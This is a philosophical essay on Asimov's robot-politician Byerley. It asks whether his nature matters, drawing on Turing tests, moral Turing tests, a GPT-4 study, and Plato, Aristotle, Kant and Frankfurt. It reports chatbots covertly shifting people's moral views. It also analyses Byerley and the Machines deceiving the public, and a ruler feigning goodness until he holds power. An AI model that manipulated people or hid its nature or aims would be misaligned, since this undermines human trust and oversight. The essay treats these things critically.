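Another problem is that Lanning has no direct knowledge of Byerley's meals, only a report from Quinn, who wants Byerley to lose. The calculation should therefore use the chance that Quinn would *say* nobody had seen a human opponent eat, which is higher than the chance that it would be true. If he would say it of one human opponent in twenty, the result is again about a quarter.

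### Refusing to be examined

The ratio of 2 for the refusal and the shield would be right if a robot were certain to refuse and half of all human candidates would do the same. The two count as one step because they come from one decision. Someone who is determined not to let Quinn see inside him, and who expects Quinn to cheat, will both refuse and wear a shield. Byerley was right to expect cheating, since the photograph that exposed the shield was itself an illegal search. Quinn doesn't mind that the search was illegal and predicts that the voters won't either.

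Quinn finds Byerley's appeal to principle "a little too high-sounding to be true". Byerley also has a less noble reason for refusing, and he hardly hides it. He points out to Quinn that the accusation has made an obscure lawyer into a world figure. A human candidate who planned to refute the charge in front of the cameras, at a time he chose, would turn down every earlier chance to refute it in private. For him the ratio is close to one. It could hardly be less than one, because a robot can't agree to an X-ray without giving itself away, so refusing can never make Byerley look more human.

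Even when a refusal is evidence, there is a good reason not to hold it against someone. If voters start to treat every refusal as suspicious, people with nothing to hide will submit to escape suspicion, until perhaps only one human being in ten still refuses. The ratio for refusing then rises from 2 to 10, and Byerley's probability of being a robot rises from 77% to 94%, though he has done nothing new. The right to refuse would be open mainly to people willing to look guilty. This is one of the arguments for the rule, found in some legal systems, that juries may not draw conclusions from a defendant's silence. The argument holds even if guilty people keep silent more often than innocent people.

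Quinn could answer that an X-ray is quick and harmless, and that the law against robots on inhabited worlds means little if a robot can escape it by refusing to be examined. This is a reasonable argument, but the same argument could be made for almost any search, including a search of Quinn.

### Who has to prove it

In "Evidence", whether Byerley is a robot decides what people may do to him. Harroway may X-ray a robot without consent, but not a man. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, deliberately uses the same device, replacing the question of whether artificial intelligence is possible with legal questions, such as whether a machine could serve as a trustee, because people in a legal setting have to say what practical difference the answer would make. In Byerley's case the answer matters before anybody knows it, because Harroway may X-ray him without consent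 only if he is a robot, which is what the X-ray is meant to establish.

Byerley breaks the circle in his own favour by pointing to the court order, which refers to a dwelling "belonging to" him. This wording shows that the court has so far presumed him human, and the presumption stands until someone overturns it. It is not evidence that he is human, because a clerk would have written the same words about a robot that everyone took for a man, so the likelihood ratio is one. *The Legal Rights of Robots* describes a real warrant aimed at a machine, from a computer theft case of the early 1970s. Investigators wanted a computer ordered to retrieve evidence of a break-in. Nobody doubted that the computer was a computer, so the warrant did not have to address its status.

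Byerley also warns Harroway that if Quinn tries again with an order that doesn't treat Byerley as human, Byerley will sue, and Quinn will have to prove him a robot "by means of information now in his possession" or pay a heavy penalty. That puts the burden of proof on the accuser and stops him from using the search to collect the evidence that would justify it. Quinn has tried from the beginning to put the burden on the accused. He tells Lanning that the company would have to prove its innocence to the government and the public, so it may as well prove it to him, and he later expects Byerley to disprove the charge too.

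The threat of a lawsuit may be partly bluff. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and on the invented figures Quinn would meet that standard, with a probability of 77%. But a high probability doesn't always win a case. If a bus of unknown ownership hits somebody, and one company runs 90% of the buses on the route, courts will almost always refuse to hold that company liable on the percentage alone. Thompson and Schumann, who give the example, note that most American courts accept figures for how common a matching trait is. Quinn's case relies on both kinds of figure, and he would have to explain where he got them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* treats the completeness of evidence as separate from its strength and sufficiency. Quinn's file is poor by that measure, since an X-ray would be more informative than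 everything in it, although Byerley is the one keeping the X-ray out.

Hubbard's law article *Do Androids Dream?*, which mentions "Evidence" among stories of robots who pass as human and take political power, divides the burden of proof differently. Hubbard imagines a university's computer system announcing that it is a person. The machine would have to show, under a suitable test, that it can think and communicate in complex ways, has a sense of itself and a plan for its life, and can live in a community with others. Then anyone who wants to deny it the right to own itself must produce a very good reason. Hubbard's machine is asking for a status it has never had, whereas Byerley is already a citizen and Quinn wants to take that status away, so there is a stronger reason to make Quinn prove his case first. A mistake would also harm Byerley far more than Quinn, since physical proof, as Calvin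 describes it, means an X-ray or dissection.

Still, presuming that Byerley is human doesn't rule out a search, because courts can order searches of people without proof of guilt. Byerley accepts this when he says that nobody can get a warrant for John's country retreat "without showing just cause". Quinn could have asked a judge to treat Byerley as a man under reasonable suspicion and order an X-ray, and Byerley could not have relied on his point about the words "belonging to". Asimov doesn't say whether the Regional Articles would allow such an order. Quinn, who believes that he has already convinced the voters, never asks for one.

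## The view that it makes no difference what Byerley is

Byerley won the election. His shield had spoiled the only X-ray photograph taken of him, and Quinn's question of whether he was a robot stayed open. In the book, Calvin's second answer is that it doesn't matter. "Besides, what difference would it make?" she asks the journalist, pointing out that Byerley had been a very good mayor.

A week before Byerley took the oath, Calvin told him that a robot would make the best possible civil executive, because the Laws would make it "incapable of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice." Byerley objected that a positronic brain had never equalled the complexity of a human one, so a robot might not be capable of the job. Calvin answered that it would have advisers, as human rulers do. Her claim about stupidity is weak, since nothing in the Laws makes a robot clever, and a dull robot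 could obey all three while running a city badly. She has a better argument about tyranny and corruption, because they usually involve harming people, which the First Law forbids.

It is odd to think both that a robot would rule better than a man and that it makes no difference whether the ruler was a robot.

### Judging by performance

Calvin's question to the journalist resembles a proposal that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1950, the same year as *I, Robot*. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a computer could do well in what he called the imitation game. As Proudfoot (2024) explains in *The Turing Test*, a human interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden players, a person and a computer pretending to be a person. The interrogator may ask about almost any subject, and then has to say which player is the computer.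 By Turing's criterion, a computer that does well can think, but one that does badly may still be able to think, because an intelligent machine might be a poor player.

Turing's test also works in only one direction, but there passing counts as evidence and failing proves nothing. Turing was asking about an ability, which a good enough performance can show, much as a good translation shows that the translator knows the language. Quinn is asking whether Byerley is a robot, and a good performance can hide that. When Calvin asks what difference it would make, she replaces Quinn's question with one like Turing's, whether Byerley could do the job.

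Proudfoot describes three accounts of why success in Turing's imitation game should count. On the behaviourist account, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive account, success is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the response-dependence account, a machine thinks if the people playing the game react to it as a thinking thing. Each has a counterpart for Byerley. A behaviourist about government would say that being a good mayor is just governing well, so his being a robot would make no difference. On the inductive version, his record is evidence of something inside him that will go on producing good government, and it would be useful to know what. On the response-dependence version, he is a good mayor if the citizens who deal with him take him for one. The journalist's horror would not count against this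 version, because he feels it only after he learns what Byerley was, whereas Turing's interrogator has to react without knowing.

Calvin sounds like a behaviourist when she talks to the journalist. When she talks to Byerley, she is closer to the inductive account, though she reasons in the opposite direction, from what is inside a robot to how it would govern.

In Turing's 1952 version of the imitation game, each member of a jury questions a single hidden player, who may be a person or a computer. Turing saw that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might call every player a machine without proper thought. Byerley's voters face much the same problem after Quinn's accusation. Anyone who calls Byerley human may later look foolish, while only a punch from Byerley or an X-ray of him could embarrass someone who calls him a robot.

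Critics of Turing's test say that it checks only for outward signs of thinking, so an imaginary machine with a vast table of stored replies could pass. Some theorists answer that no such machine could pass in the actual world, and that Turing was concerned with real machines. The objection has a practical side for Byerley, because a mayor who looked up every decision in a table of good decisions would govern well only until something happened that wasn't in the table.

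Researchers have often announced that a computer has passed the Turing test. Proudfoot wrote in 2024 that none of the reported tests had followed Turing's specifications. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* mentions another announcement, from March 2025, about a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text how to write its own.

### The moral Turing test

Allen, Varner and Zinser applied Turing's idea to morality in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). People disagree about what morality requires, so checking a machine's verdicts against the correct theory of ethics would first require a theory that everybody accepted. Their moral Turing test avoids this problem. Judges discuss moral questions with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if they can't identify it more often than they would by chance.

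The moral Turing test's inventors saw that it rewards skill in talking about morality, and people who talk well about right and wrong don't always act well. They therefore considered showing judges paired descriptions of things that a person and a machine had actually done, without any detail that would identify either. But a judge who noticed that one of the two never lied or lost its temper would guess that it was the machine, so the machine could fail by behaving too well. To prevent this, they proposed a comparative moral Turing test, in which judges say which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if they don't choose it more often than the person.

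Quinn treats Byerley's spotless record as a reason for suspicion. The comparative test removes this fault in his case, because the same record would pass.

Allen and his co-authors doubted the comparative test too. A machine might pass it and still occasionally do something dreadful, if its other acts made up for this in the count. Ordinary people are also a low standard, and we may reasonably expect more of a machine we build. Calvin would probably agree. She tells Byerley at their first meeting that robots differ from men because they are "essentially decent", and she compares him with the very best human beings.

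In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (2023), Thomas and Hussain object that the different versions of the test measure conversation and leave out morally significant actions. The objection is less fair to the version with paired descriptions of deeds, although whoever writes the descriptions decides what the judges learn. It does apply to the experiment based on the test that Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues report in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024).

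### An experiment with GPT-4

The researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since surpassed. They began with ten short descriptions of bad behaviour, some of it immoral and some merely unconventional. In one, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. Sixty-eight students in an introductory philosophy course had explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and raters picked the best answers. GPT-4 answered the same question with a limit of 600 characters. Its answers were still longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324.

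A sample of American adults, 286 after exclusions, then read the ten pairs of answers side by side, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one.

The readers rated GPT-4's answers above the students' on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, as Aharoni and colleagues had predicted. They had also predicted that readers would be unable to pick out the computer, but the readers did significantly better than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

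The students were beginners, although the raters had chosen their best work. GPT-4 did nothing but write, and even a robber could easily explain why armed robbery is wrong.

Aharoni and colleagues worried that people might accept harmful moral guidance from a machine because it sounds good. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a relevant experiment. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. Their ratings moved in the direction the first chatbot argued for, whether stricter or more lenient, by about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations at first, and the shift had grown to about 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. The control conversations did not change their ratings. The participants did not realise that the first chatbot was trying to persuade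 them, and they found it no more likable or convincing than the control. Their views about punishment did not change.

The sample was small, and the participants were judging scenarios, not the chatbot. But the claim that performance settles the matter depends on judges whose standards stay the same, and these participants' standards changed without their noticing. Byerley influences the voters' standards in a similar way, since they judge him by a test that his own men taught them.

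### The guarantee inside the robot

Calvin prefers a robot ruler because a constraint in its brain would make it incapable of tyranny, whatever the temptation. A human mayor who has never taken a bribe might take one tomorrow. By her own argument, it matters a great deal whether Byerley is a robot, because even a very good man would give the city only good prospects and not a guarantee. A voter who shared her opinion of robots would want to know the answer as much as Quinn does, but in order to vote for Byerley.

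Calvin's two remarks are easier to reconcile if we consider when she makes them. She praises robot rulers to Byerley before he has governed anything, and she asks the journalist what difference it would make if he had been a robot after he has died. A guarantee of good conduct is valuable only for future decisions, and by then Byerley has made all of his. Learning what he was can't change how well he governed. Her question is therefore reasonable about a dead official, but not about a candidate, who has yet to govern.

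Someone who thinks that performance is everything could accept this and still defend the view. We would not care whether a robot had the First Law if having it made no difference to how the robot would behave in any situation. So conduct is still what matters, provided we include what the ruler will do and what he would have done if events had gone differently. This seems right as an account of good government, though whether he would deserve praise for conduct that his brain forced on him is a separate question. But this defense gives up the claim that Byerley's nature makes no difference, because his nature is some of the best evidence the voters could have about his future conduct.

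The guarantee is also weaker than Calvin makes it sound. In "The Evitable Conflict", Byerley is World Co-ordinator and suspects the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines running the world's economy, of deliberately disobeying them. He tells Calvin he will outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post, and require applicants for executive and technical jobs to swear in writing that they don't belong to it. He concedes that this means "a certain surrender of basic civil liberties", though twenty years earlier he had told Quinn that he would maintain other people's rights once elected. Calvin objects that the plan won't work and rests on a false premise, because the Machines have already allowed for the disobedience, but she doesn't call it tyrannical.

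If Byerley is a robot, as Calvin believes, then a robot can at least plan to take away people's liberties. He fears that the Society will bring back war, and the First Law requires a robot to prevent harm, so the Law may even have led him to the plan. A robot would then be "incapable of tyranny" only when it did not think tyranny necessary for people's safety, and human tyrants often claim that theirs is necessary. If Byerley is human, the episode is not evidence about robots, but it shows that twenty years of good government did not guarantee that his next decision would be good. The story ends before he acts on the plan.

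### Cases that have not come up

Past conduct covers only the situations that have arisen, and even a long clean record is weaker evidence of good character than people tend to think. A human mayor who gives in to one temptation in fifty would still resist a hundred in a row about 13% of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). If he gave in only once in a thousand times, he would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record after 3,000 temptations. These figures assume that all temptations are alike and that he doesn't behave better because people are watching. A World Co-ordinator has powers that no mayor has, so Byerley's years as mayor include no examples of how he would use them.

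Research on language models gives a loose parallel. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rated 464 moral scenarios that psychologists had already used with human participants. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), however, found systematic differences between models and people in choices between competing ethical considerations. Together, the studies show that very close agreement on one set of cases can coexist with disagreement on another. Because they used different tasks, they don't prove that models agree with us only on easy questions.

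We elect people even though every candidate's record is incomplete, but voters can also judge a human candidate by what they have learned from a lifetime among human beings. They know roughly what greed, fear, flattery and old age do to people, and they use this to guess how the candidate will behave in higher office. If Byerley is a robot, that knowledge is about a different kind of thing. Calvin would say that the voters would then be underestimating him, and she may be right, but they could not learn this from his record alone.

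### Voters who did not know

A ruler who governs perfectly may still lack the right to govern. If Byerley is a robot, the city elected a mayor whose presence on Earth was illegal, after he staged a blow to persuade voters that he was human. Politicians keep many things private, but he would have deceived the voters about the only issue in the campaign, so they did not consent to rule by a robot.

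Calvin thinks a robot ruler would keep its secret even after leaving office, because the truth would hurt people. In "The Evitable Conflict", she says the Machines similarly won't explain what they are doing, because knowing that they direct the future "may make us unhappy and may hurt our pride". She thereby concedes that the difference matters to the people concerned, and she makes the First Law a reason for deceiving them.

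The best defence of Byerley is that the voters had no right to know what he was, because they would only have used the answer to discriminate. Calvin calls the journalist's prejudice against robots "quite unreasoning". When a candidate hides his ancestry from bigoted voters, we usually blame the voters and don't think he has lost his right to the office. Calvin also denies that people lose much when Machines rule them. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its future, she replies that it never had any, because that future had always depended on economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war.

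The comparison with ancestry fails because being a robot affects fitness for office. Under the Second Law, a robot must obey orders that harm nobody, so if John built Byerley, John may be able to run the city through him. An unprejudiced voter could object to that, just as he would object to a human mayor who took instructions from a patron. Calvin's point about economic forces is weaker still. The weather also limits people's control over their lives, but nobody hides it from them, whereas a robot Byerley would be hiding what he is.

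Real people react to machines with less horror than the journalist does. In the experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, about 195 people each judged the behaviour of either a human or an AI in a dilemma. The average morality rating was 61.7 for the human and 53.1 for the AI. But the two groups did not differ significantly over whether the behaviour was permissible or wrong, and the kind of agent explained only about 2% of the variation in the morality ratings. Participants seem to have accepted the same behaviour from the AI as from a person, but thought slightly less of the AI.

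In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated 14 AIs and 12 other entities on mind and morality. They consistently distinguished the AIs from the rest in their ability to think and feel and in how much moral concern they deserved, but their views of the AIs' capacity to do right or wrong varied more. *Who Gets the Kidney?* notes that in several earlier studies people judged a model's moral advice more balanced or more empathetic than a human's, yet remained reluctant to delegate moral authority to machines. People like these might admire a robot mayor's record and still not want a robot as mayor. Good government by a disguised robot would not show that they had given up that preference.

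### Imitation or verification

The moral Turing test still has defenders. Bohn argued for it in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Proudfoot replied the same year, and Bohn answered in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). Arnold and Scheutz, whom Thomas and Hussain cite for the objection about actions, argued in 2016 that a test of moral performance shouldn't rest on imitation at all. They said such a test is open to deception, can be passed by a system with inadequate reasoning, and can accept moral performance below what the system is capable of. They preferred verification, in which designers make a system's reasoning transparent and accountable so that people who examine it can reliably tell how the system will act.

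The charge of deception fits Byerley, since his most famous act was a trick. One can reply that twenty years of good government are much harder to fake than a conversation, and that a ruler who pretends to be good by governing well every day gives the public what it wanted. This reply holds only as long as the pretence is useful to the ruler. It would fail if he were waiting for enough power to stop pretending, and Byerley ends up in the highest office in the world.

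Bad reasoning can also produce good conduct for a while. Two mayors might refuse the same bribe, one because taking it would harm the city and the other because he thought it too small, but the second would accept a bigger one. A defender of the test can answer that we don't inspect human officials' reasoning either, and that the reasons they give are often invented afterward. But we don't inspect their reasoning because we can't, and that is a poor excuse for ignoring a machine's reasoning where its builders can make it visible. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* raises a broader worry. We now call phones and cars smart without considering them thoughtful or wise, so "thinking" no longer implies thoughtfulness or wisdom. If goodness came to mean passing a performance test, its meaning might narrow in the same way.

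A robot that must pass as human performs below its ability, because it has to hide whatever it does better than people. If Byerley doesn't need sleep, the city loses the work he could have done each night he pretends to be in bed. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the comparative test, because a machine can pass it by being better than people, as GPT-4 did. That would not have helped Byerley, who would have been legally removed as soon as he admitted why he was better.

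Asimov's robots should be ideal for verification. The engineers work out each brain on paper, and Calvin trusts robots mainly because she knows what the engineers put into them. Verifying what Byerley is would require looking inside him, which he refuses to allow. By the time of "The Evitable Conflict," even U.S. Robots can't verify its own products. Its director of research tells Byerley that no human could check the Machines, because the engineers used each brain to design a more complicated one, through about ten steps. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain an apparent error, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin still trusts it because of the First Law, but she is assuming that the Law remained intact through every step, which nobody can check.

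## The view that goodness depends on motive and freedom

Suppose somebody looked inside Byerley, found a positronic brain, and confirmed that the First Law was intact. The voters would then have the guarantee that Calvin valued. Some might also feel cheated, because they had admired him for never hurting anyone when he was unable to. Their reaction would reflect the view that goodness depends on why someone acts as he does, and perhaps also on whether he could have acted differently. On this view, a robot could match a good man's conduct in every detail for its whole life without being good.

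Philosophers developed the view that goodness depends on motive long before anyone wrote about robots, because they worried about people who behave well for the wrong reasons.

### The ring and the reputation

In Book II of Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates to show that justice is worth having for its own sake. To provoke a good answer, he makes the opposite case as strongly as he can, though he says he doesn't believe it. He argues that people would most like to wrong others and go unpunished, but they know that others would then wrong them too, which they would hate even more. So they agree on laws against wronging each other and call obedience to those laws justice, and they obey because they are too weak to do wrong and get away with it.

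Glaucon supports this with the story of Gyges, a shepherd who took a gold ring from a corpse and found that turning it on his finger made him invisible. He got himself sent to the royal court, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He thinks both would soon rob the market and kill whomever they liked. He concludes that the just man had been just only out of necessity.

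If Byerley is a robot, he would behave better with the ring of Gyges than Glaucon expects anyone to. The First Law is built into his brain, so he would be harmless even when invisible. But Glaucon would not admire him for it, because the robot, like the people Glaucon describes, is harmless out of necessity. The ring removes outside pressures, such as police and gossip, but not inner constraints. It would expose a man who behaves well only because he fears getting caught, but it could not distinguish a man who cares about other people from a machine that is unable to hurt them.

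Glaucon's other thought experiment compares a perfectly unjust man with a perfectly just one. The unjust man is so skilled that he does the worst things while enjoying the best reputation, and he can talk his way out of trouble if any of them come to light. Everyone must take the just man for the worst of men until he dies, because otherwise people would honour and reward him, and nobody could tell whether he cared about justice or the rewards. Glaucon adds that the admirers of injustice expect such a man to be whipped, blinded and impaled.

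Byerley goes through a mild version of this. For part of the campaign much of the city takes him for a monster, yet he remains as courteous as before, even to the man who comes to X-ray him. Glaucon would not accept this as proof, because Byerley expects to get his reputation back and has a plan to do it. In that respect he is more like the unjust man, who is clever, persuasive and able to recover. Glaucon's just man wishes "to be and not to seem good", whereas Byerley struck the blow on the balcony only to seem human. Admittedly, nobody wins an election without caring how he seems, so Glaucon's just man could never have become mayor. But once Byerley is in office he has the honours that, on Glaucon's argument, make it impossible to know a man's reasons.

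Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that most people who condemn injustice do so out of cowardice, age or weakness, and become unjust as soon as they get the power. He excepts the few who have an inspired hatred of injustice or have learned the truth about it. Byerley ends up with as much power as any official on Earth and, apart from his plan against the Society for Humanity, doesn't seem to abuse it. If he is human, he belongs among the exceptions. If he is a robot, he may hate injustice too, but his clean record isn't evidence of that, since he would have had to avoid harming people anyway.

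### Acting as a just person acts

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we become just by doing just acts, as people become builders by building. He considers the objection that someone who does just acts must already be just, and answers with an example from grammar. A person can produce a correct sentence by luck, or because somebody told him what to say, but he is a grammarian only when the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar.

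Aristotle holds that virtue requires more than a skill such as grammar does. A well-made object is good whatever its maker was thinking, but a person acts justly only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchangeable character. He says that for virtue the knowledge matters little and the other two conditions are everything.

Suppose Byerley is a robot and declines to prosecute a man whose guilt he doubts. He knows what he is doing. In the theory Calvin recounts to him, his builder obtained a brain with the greatest capacity then available for judging ethical problems. His character is also firmer than any human being's, since nothing that happens to him will weaken the First Law's hold on him.

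The difficult condition is choosing the act for its own sake. If the First Law works like a brake, stopping a robot whenever it is about to harm someone, the robot doesn't meet this condition. If the Law works by making the robot care what happens to people, it spares a man because he would suffer, and it is hard to see what more the condition could require. Asimov's characters describe the Law in both ways. In "The Evitable Conflict" Byerley says that the Machines have "the good of humanity at heart through the overwhelming force of the First ...". Calvin expects that a robot which had killed a madman to save a houseful of people might itself go mad, which fits the idea that the Law makes robots care better than the idea that it only stops them.

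Aristotle provides a further objection, because he denies that anyone is virtuous by nature. A stone naturally falls, and nobody can train it to rise "by throwing it up ten thousand times." Nature makes us able to acquire the virtues, but we get them only by practice. A robot has the First Law as soon as the engineers finish its brain, and, as with the stone, practice can't change how it is made to behave. So if Byerley were a robot, never having hurt anyone would not be a virtue in him.

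This objection leaves out much of Byerley's conduct. The Laws may favour leaving doubtful cases untried and paying for research into the brains of criminals, but they don't specify either. They certainly don't require him to carry John into the garden when John has a wheelchair. Calvin says that, in Quinn's theory, the crippled man trained the robot to be everything he would have been himself, and Aristotle thinks people become good through training. A robot Byerley could therefore have acquired some virtues much as people do, besides the harmlessness he was built with.

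Aristotle also suggests how an observer might detect character. A man who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if he enjoys abstaining, but not if it annoys him. When John asks why he can't use the wheelchair, Byerley says he would rather carry John. That stated preference is a better clue to his character than the carrying alone, but a robot able to fake eating a meal could presumably fake enjoyment too.

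### The honest shopkeeper

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant holds that enjoying a good act does not add to its moral worth. He also describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy as cheaply as anyone else. This doesn't show that the merchant is honest on principle, because cheating would hurt his business. Kant says that such a man acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, so his act has no moral worth. To explain the example, Velleman compares two shopkeepers. One gives correct change to attract customers, while the other would prefer to shortchange them and refrains only because it is wrong. Anyone counting the change would see no difference, but on Kant's view only the second shopkeeper's act has moral worth.

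Kant treats kindness the same way. Some people love to make others happy, and he thinks this deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem. If grief left such a man with no feeling for others and he still helped them out of duty, his act would have real moral worth for the first time. This is less harsh than it sounds, because *moral worth* is a narrow term. The commentary *About the Groundwork* points out that Kant has no reason to deny that an act done from kindness can be morally admirable. A robot that was kind because its brain made it kind might deserve at least that admiration.

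Kant cares about motive partly because it affects conduct. Someone who does right for a non-moral reason does so only by luck, and the same reason will more often lead him to do wrong. A merchant who is honest for profit will cheat when cheating pays. This argument doesn't apply to a law-bound robot, because the Laws make its conduct more dependable than a sense of duty makes a human's. A follower of Kant who still denies that the robot is good must say that acting from duty is valuable even when it changes nothing that anyone does. Kant does believe this. He says a good will that achieved nothing would still keep its full worth.

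Kant's account gives reasons to doubt that a robot could act from duty. Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its own idea of a law. A stone falls without knowing anything about gravity. Byerley knows about the Laws and can argue about them, but if he is a robot, he would keep them even if he had never heard of them. Kant also says that we impose the moral law on ourselves, whereas engineers imposed the Laws on Asimov's robots. Giskard, a robot in a later novel, is a partial exception. *Asimov et l'acceptabilité des robots* (Béland and Legault, 2019) describes how he works out for himself a Zeroth Law, which puts humanity ahead of any individual. The exception is only partial because he deduced the new law from Laws that had been programmed into him.

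The robot's inability to do wrong does not disqualify it from being good. Kant thinks that a perfectly good will, or holy will, such as God's, would always do right of its own accord, so it would make no sense to tell it what it ought to do. Calvin could say that a robot is more like this holy will than like the merchant. But a holy will does right because it sees what is good, whereas a robot does whatever its makers have built into it. In "Little Lost Robot" the company left the duty to rescue people out of a few brains, and nothing in those robots restored it. U.S. Robots decides what a robot must do, and it could have decided badly.

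If moral worth depends on motive, an observer has to find out what the motive was, and Kant admits that this can't be done with certainty even for human beings. He says it is absolutely impossible to establish from experience a single case in which someone acted from duty alone. We like to credit ourselves with noble motives, he writes, but "we can never fully get behind the covert incentives." Even when the strictest self-examination finds nothing except duty that could have moved us to some great sacrifice, the real cause may have been a hidden impulse of self-love.

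Kant says we can't infer that a motive was absent just because we failed to notice it, which is the same logic as in Byerley's complaint about his meals. So a man who examines his own conscience can't be sure that he is better than the merchant. Kant doesn't conclude that duty is an illusion, since he thinks reason can require us to be completely honest with our friends even if no friend has ever been completely honest.

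### If he could not have done otherwise

Someone might think we don't need to consider motives, because a robot Byerley could not have hurt anyone and so deserves no credit for not doing so. This argument relies on the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an act unless he could have acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this principle with everyday excuses such as "I couldn't help it" and notes that it has had broad support.

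Even if the principle is true, Byerley would lose credit at most for what the Laws left him no choice about. The Laws leave a robot many choices. He could have taken up another profession, for example, or let John use the wheelchair.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. When a hypnotist or an inner compulsion makes someone act, the same thing produces the act and rules out any alternative. According to Frankfurt, we excuse the person because of what produced the act, but we mistakenly think it is because he had no alternative.

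He first separates the two with an example involving a threat. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, he isn't responsible for the act. But if he acts on his earlier decision, he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even if the threat would have been enough to make him do it. A critic could reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

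So Frankfurt changed the story. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell in advance what Jones will decide, perhaps because Jones's face twitches before only one of the two decisions. If Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes, Black will make him decide the other way, if necessary by manipulating his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. But Black had no effect on what happened, and Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse Jones or to refuse him any praise he would normally deserve.

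In Byerley's case, the First Law can take Black's place. A man in the street insults Byerley, who feels sorry for him and walks on. The Law would have stopped Byerley if he had been about to hit the man, but it did not have to. By Frankfurt's reasoning, Byerley deserves the same credit as a human being who walked on out of pity. But if the Law made him walk on, and pity had nothing to do with it, the Law is like the hypnotist. It both rules out the alternative and produces the act, so Black's example no longer supports giving Byerley credit.

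Asimov's First Law can't always wait in the background as Black does, because it has to make robots act as well as stop them, as it presumably did when Robbie rescued Gloria. But it may do this by giving the robot a concern for people, and then we have to decide whether a concern that somebody else installed can be the robot's own reason for acting. A mother who runs into the road after her child did not choose to love the child and perhaps could not have stayed on the pavement, yet we don't think of her as acting under a compulsion. A kleptomaniac steals because of an urge he would gladly be rid of. I think a robot that would keep the First Law if someone offered to remove it is more like the mother, but nobody watching the robot walk away from an insult could tell which of the two it resembled. Frankfurt admits the same difficulty about Jones and the threat, where it would be very hard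 to know which of Jones's reasons had moved him.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common objection to the story about Black, known as the flicker of freedom. Black needs some advance sign of what Jones will decide, such as the twitch, and Jones could have given a different sign, so he did have an alternative, if only a slight one. By this reasoning, a robot would keep a flicker of freedom if it could begin to decide to hit someone before the Law stopped it, but not if the Law shaped its decisions from the start. But we would admire Byerley for walking on out of pity, and it is hard to believe that we should stop admiring him if we learned that he could not have twitched.

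*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* accepts compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes settle everything they do, but finds Frankfurt's defense of it bad and says it shouldn't persuade anybody who starts from common sense. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that someone can accept Frankfurt's point about Black and still believe that nobody is responsible if earlier causes settle everything. That belief would count against a robot Byerley even without the First Law, since engineers work out each positronic brain on paper to predict its responses. It would also count against a human Byerley if human brains are just as predictable in principle, because our lack of plans for a human brain doesn't make a person free.

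### Praise without the power to do wrong

Wolf (1980) argues in *Asymmetrical freedom* that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons has the freedom that responsibility requires, even if earlier causes determined the act, but that someone who does the wrong thing is responsible only if he could have done otherwise.

The asymmetry is easier to accept once we ask why we want freedom. Wolf (1990), in *Freedom Within Reason*, argues that some forces beyond our control support our freedom, because they enable us to see the world as it is. We want to be independent of whatever stops us from choosing how to live with a sufficient understanding of the world, which doesn't require independence from the world itself. According to *Freedom and Reason*, a discussion of her work, Wolf asks why anyone would want even the ability to act for reasons other than goodness and truth. For example,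 a shopkeeper who could not bring himself to cheat a child would lack an ability that nobody has reason to want.

Suppose Byerley was right to refuse to prosecute a man who may be innocent. If he refused because an innocent man would have suffered, he had the right reason, and on Wolf's view he deserves credit whether or not the First Law left him any choice. If the prospect of harm triggered his refusal automatically, and he had no idea why harm matters, he did the right thing without the right reason and would deserve no credit.

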